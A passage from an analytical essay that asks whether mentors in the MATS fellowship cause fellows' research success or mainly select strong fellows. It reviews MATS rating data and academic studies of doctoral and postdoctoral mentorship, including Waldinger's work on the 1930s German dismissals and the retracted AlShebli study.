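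Mentors rate their own fellows, so a generous mentor could look like an effective one. MATS also reports that a single factor explains 60–70% of the variation in these ratings, which suggests that a mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to rate everything about her highly.

Selection may still work even though applications only weakly predict how well fellows do. MATS had already rejected most applicants, so the fellows it could study all had fairly strong applications and differed less than the full pool did. The coding test, for example, predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings of fellows. The test may be a poor guide to research ability, as the analysis concludes. But applicants who got in despite low scores probably impressed reviewers in some other way, which would hide part of the test's value.

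The results count somewhat against a very large selection effect. Mentors with only this application data couldn't pick out exceptional applicants nearly as well as the mentors in the invented example did. But many mentors also use interviews and work tests, and Nanda sees applicants do two weeks of research before he makes his final choice.

### Studies of mentorship in science

Studies of doctoral training have much larger samples than studies of fellowships and can follow people for decades, but better students also tend to choose better supervisors. The studies below use different methods to separate the supervisor's effect from this selection.

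Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used an event that changed the quality of university departments for reasons unrelated to their students. In 1933 and 1934 the Nazi government dismissed 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, mostly because they were Jewish. Those professors accounted for 47% of the profession's output, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 professors, while some departments lost none. Waldinger compared how students' results changed in affected and unaffected departments, using data on 690 students who received doctorates between 1923 and 1938.

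He measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations. An increase of one standard deviation in quality raised a student's probability of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, compared with an average of 24%. It also raised the probability of becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points, compared with an average of 19%.

This is the strongest evidence here that senior researchers improve their students' work, because the government didn't choose which professors to dismiss according to how promising their students were. But Waldinger measured whole departments rather than individual supervisors, and a student who lost a brilliant supervisor could also lose good lectures, an active seminar and useful contacts. Students usually spent about three years on their dissertations, compared with 10 to 12 weeks in the main phase of MATS. The quality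 of mathematics departments also varied widely, whereas MATS's advisers have already turned away the prospective mentors they rated lowest. I therefore expect smaller differences between MATS mentors.

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017. It matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with others who had been similar until then on 11 attributes, including citations, number of students and university rank. Nobody knew yet who would win a prize, so mentors with similar records should have attracted equally good students. The two groups of protégés did get first jobs at universities of similar rank.

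Protégés of future prizewinners were about five times as likely to win prizes themselves. The ratio fell to 2.1 after the researchers controlled for other differences, such as the protégé's citations and co-authors. Election to the US National Academy of Sciences was 1.4 times as likely. All of these protégés graduated before their mentor's prize year, but those who graduated shortly before it could still have benefited from the mentor's new fame. The researchers therefore looked separately at protégés who graduated at least ten years before the prize, and found a raw ratio of 5.7, slightly higher than for the whole group. They also excluded citations to papers that protégés wrote with their mentors. The mentor's reputation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

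However, matching on visible attributes can miss what students know about professors. A good student may hear from other students that a professor has unusually good ideas, well before any prize committee notices. The best students might then choose future prizewinners for the same hidden quality that the researchers wanted to measure.

Two of the study's other findings make it hard to apply to fellowships. For about ten years after graduation, protégés of future prizewinners had weaker records than the comparison group, with 28 citations a year compared with 37, and they overtook it only later. Protégés also did best when they left their mentors' topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors. People already good enough to start a new line of work may find it easier to leave, so leaving may not have caused their success.

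Fellows usually work on the mentor's agenda, publish with the mentor and finish within a year or so. If mentors mainly teach fellows how to do original research, most of the benefit would appear years later, in papers that aren't counted as fellowship results. A breakout result within a few months is more likely to come from the mentor's direct help or the fellow's existing ability than from anything the fellow learned during the fellowship.

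*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) analysed 18,856 biomedical researchers who had both a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. The postdoctoral mentor mattered more for success, and researchers did better when they combined the ideas of both. Cloud may be an example, if he brought an interest in distillation from Turner's stream to his project with Evans and Marks. But each researcher in the study has one career, not a separate result under each mentor as P does, so Liénard and colleagues couldn't subtract one result from the other. Postdoctoral mentors also choose people who already have a record, which could make the mentors look more influential than they are.

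A mentor's contribution may also change over time. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They measured how many students each mathematician later trained rather than the quality of their research, although those with more students also tended to publish more. They compared the real family tree of mentors and students with randomly rearranged versions.

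Among mentors who trained at least ten students, students from the first third of the mentor's career went on to train 29% more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer. Students of mentors who trained fewer than three trained 37% more than expected. The paper suggests that busy mentors may give each student less time as their careers progress, but ambitious students may also prefer mentors whose careers are still rising. Ma and colleagues likewise found that protégés did worse when their mentors had more students.

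The number of students a mathematician trains is a poor measure of breakout results, and a fellowship is too short to show a pattern over a whole career. Still, a mentor whose success brings him more fellows may help each one less, even as his total number of good papers rises.

*Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, a September 2026 preprint by Zeng, Bu and colleagues, looks separately at success during and after training for 239,931 pairs of mentors and mentees in the biosciences. It measures success by counting papers in journals that rank in the top 5% on three citation measures. Mentees who wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor, or who had more fellow students, tended to publish in these journals more often during training but less often after graduation.

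The paper describes this as an association rather than proof of cause. Close collaboration might make mentees dependent, or mentors might work more closely with those who need more help. The sample also leaves out mentees who never published with their mentor. Still, the result for the training period is the closest match to a fellowship paper, because it concerns supervised work. A fellow's paper with a mentor may therefore show what the two can do together without predicting what the fellow will do alone.

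The largest study, *The Impact of Informal Mentorship in Academic Collaborations* (AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan, 2019), examined 2.5 million pairs of junior and senior scientists. It reported that working with highly cited seniors raised the citations of a junior's later papers by up to 36%. *Nature Communications* published a version in November 2020, but the three researchers retracted it about five weeks later. Their *Retraction Note* (2020) explains that they had treated any senior co-author in the same discipline and institution as a mentor and had not validated their measure of a mentor's quality. They still believe their findings about co-authorship are valid.

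We therefore can't learn from this study what mentors do for fellows. The objection also applies, on a smaller scale, to the earlier count of MATS papers, which attributes three of its twelve papers to a mentor based only on author order.
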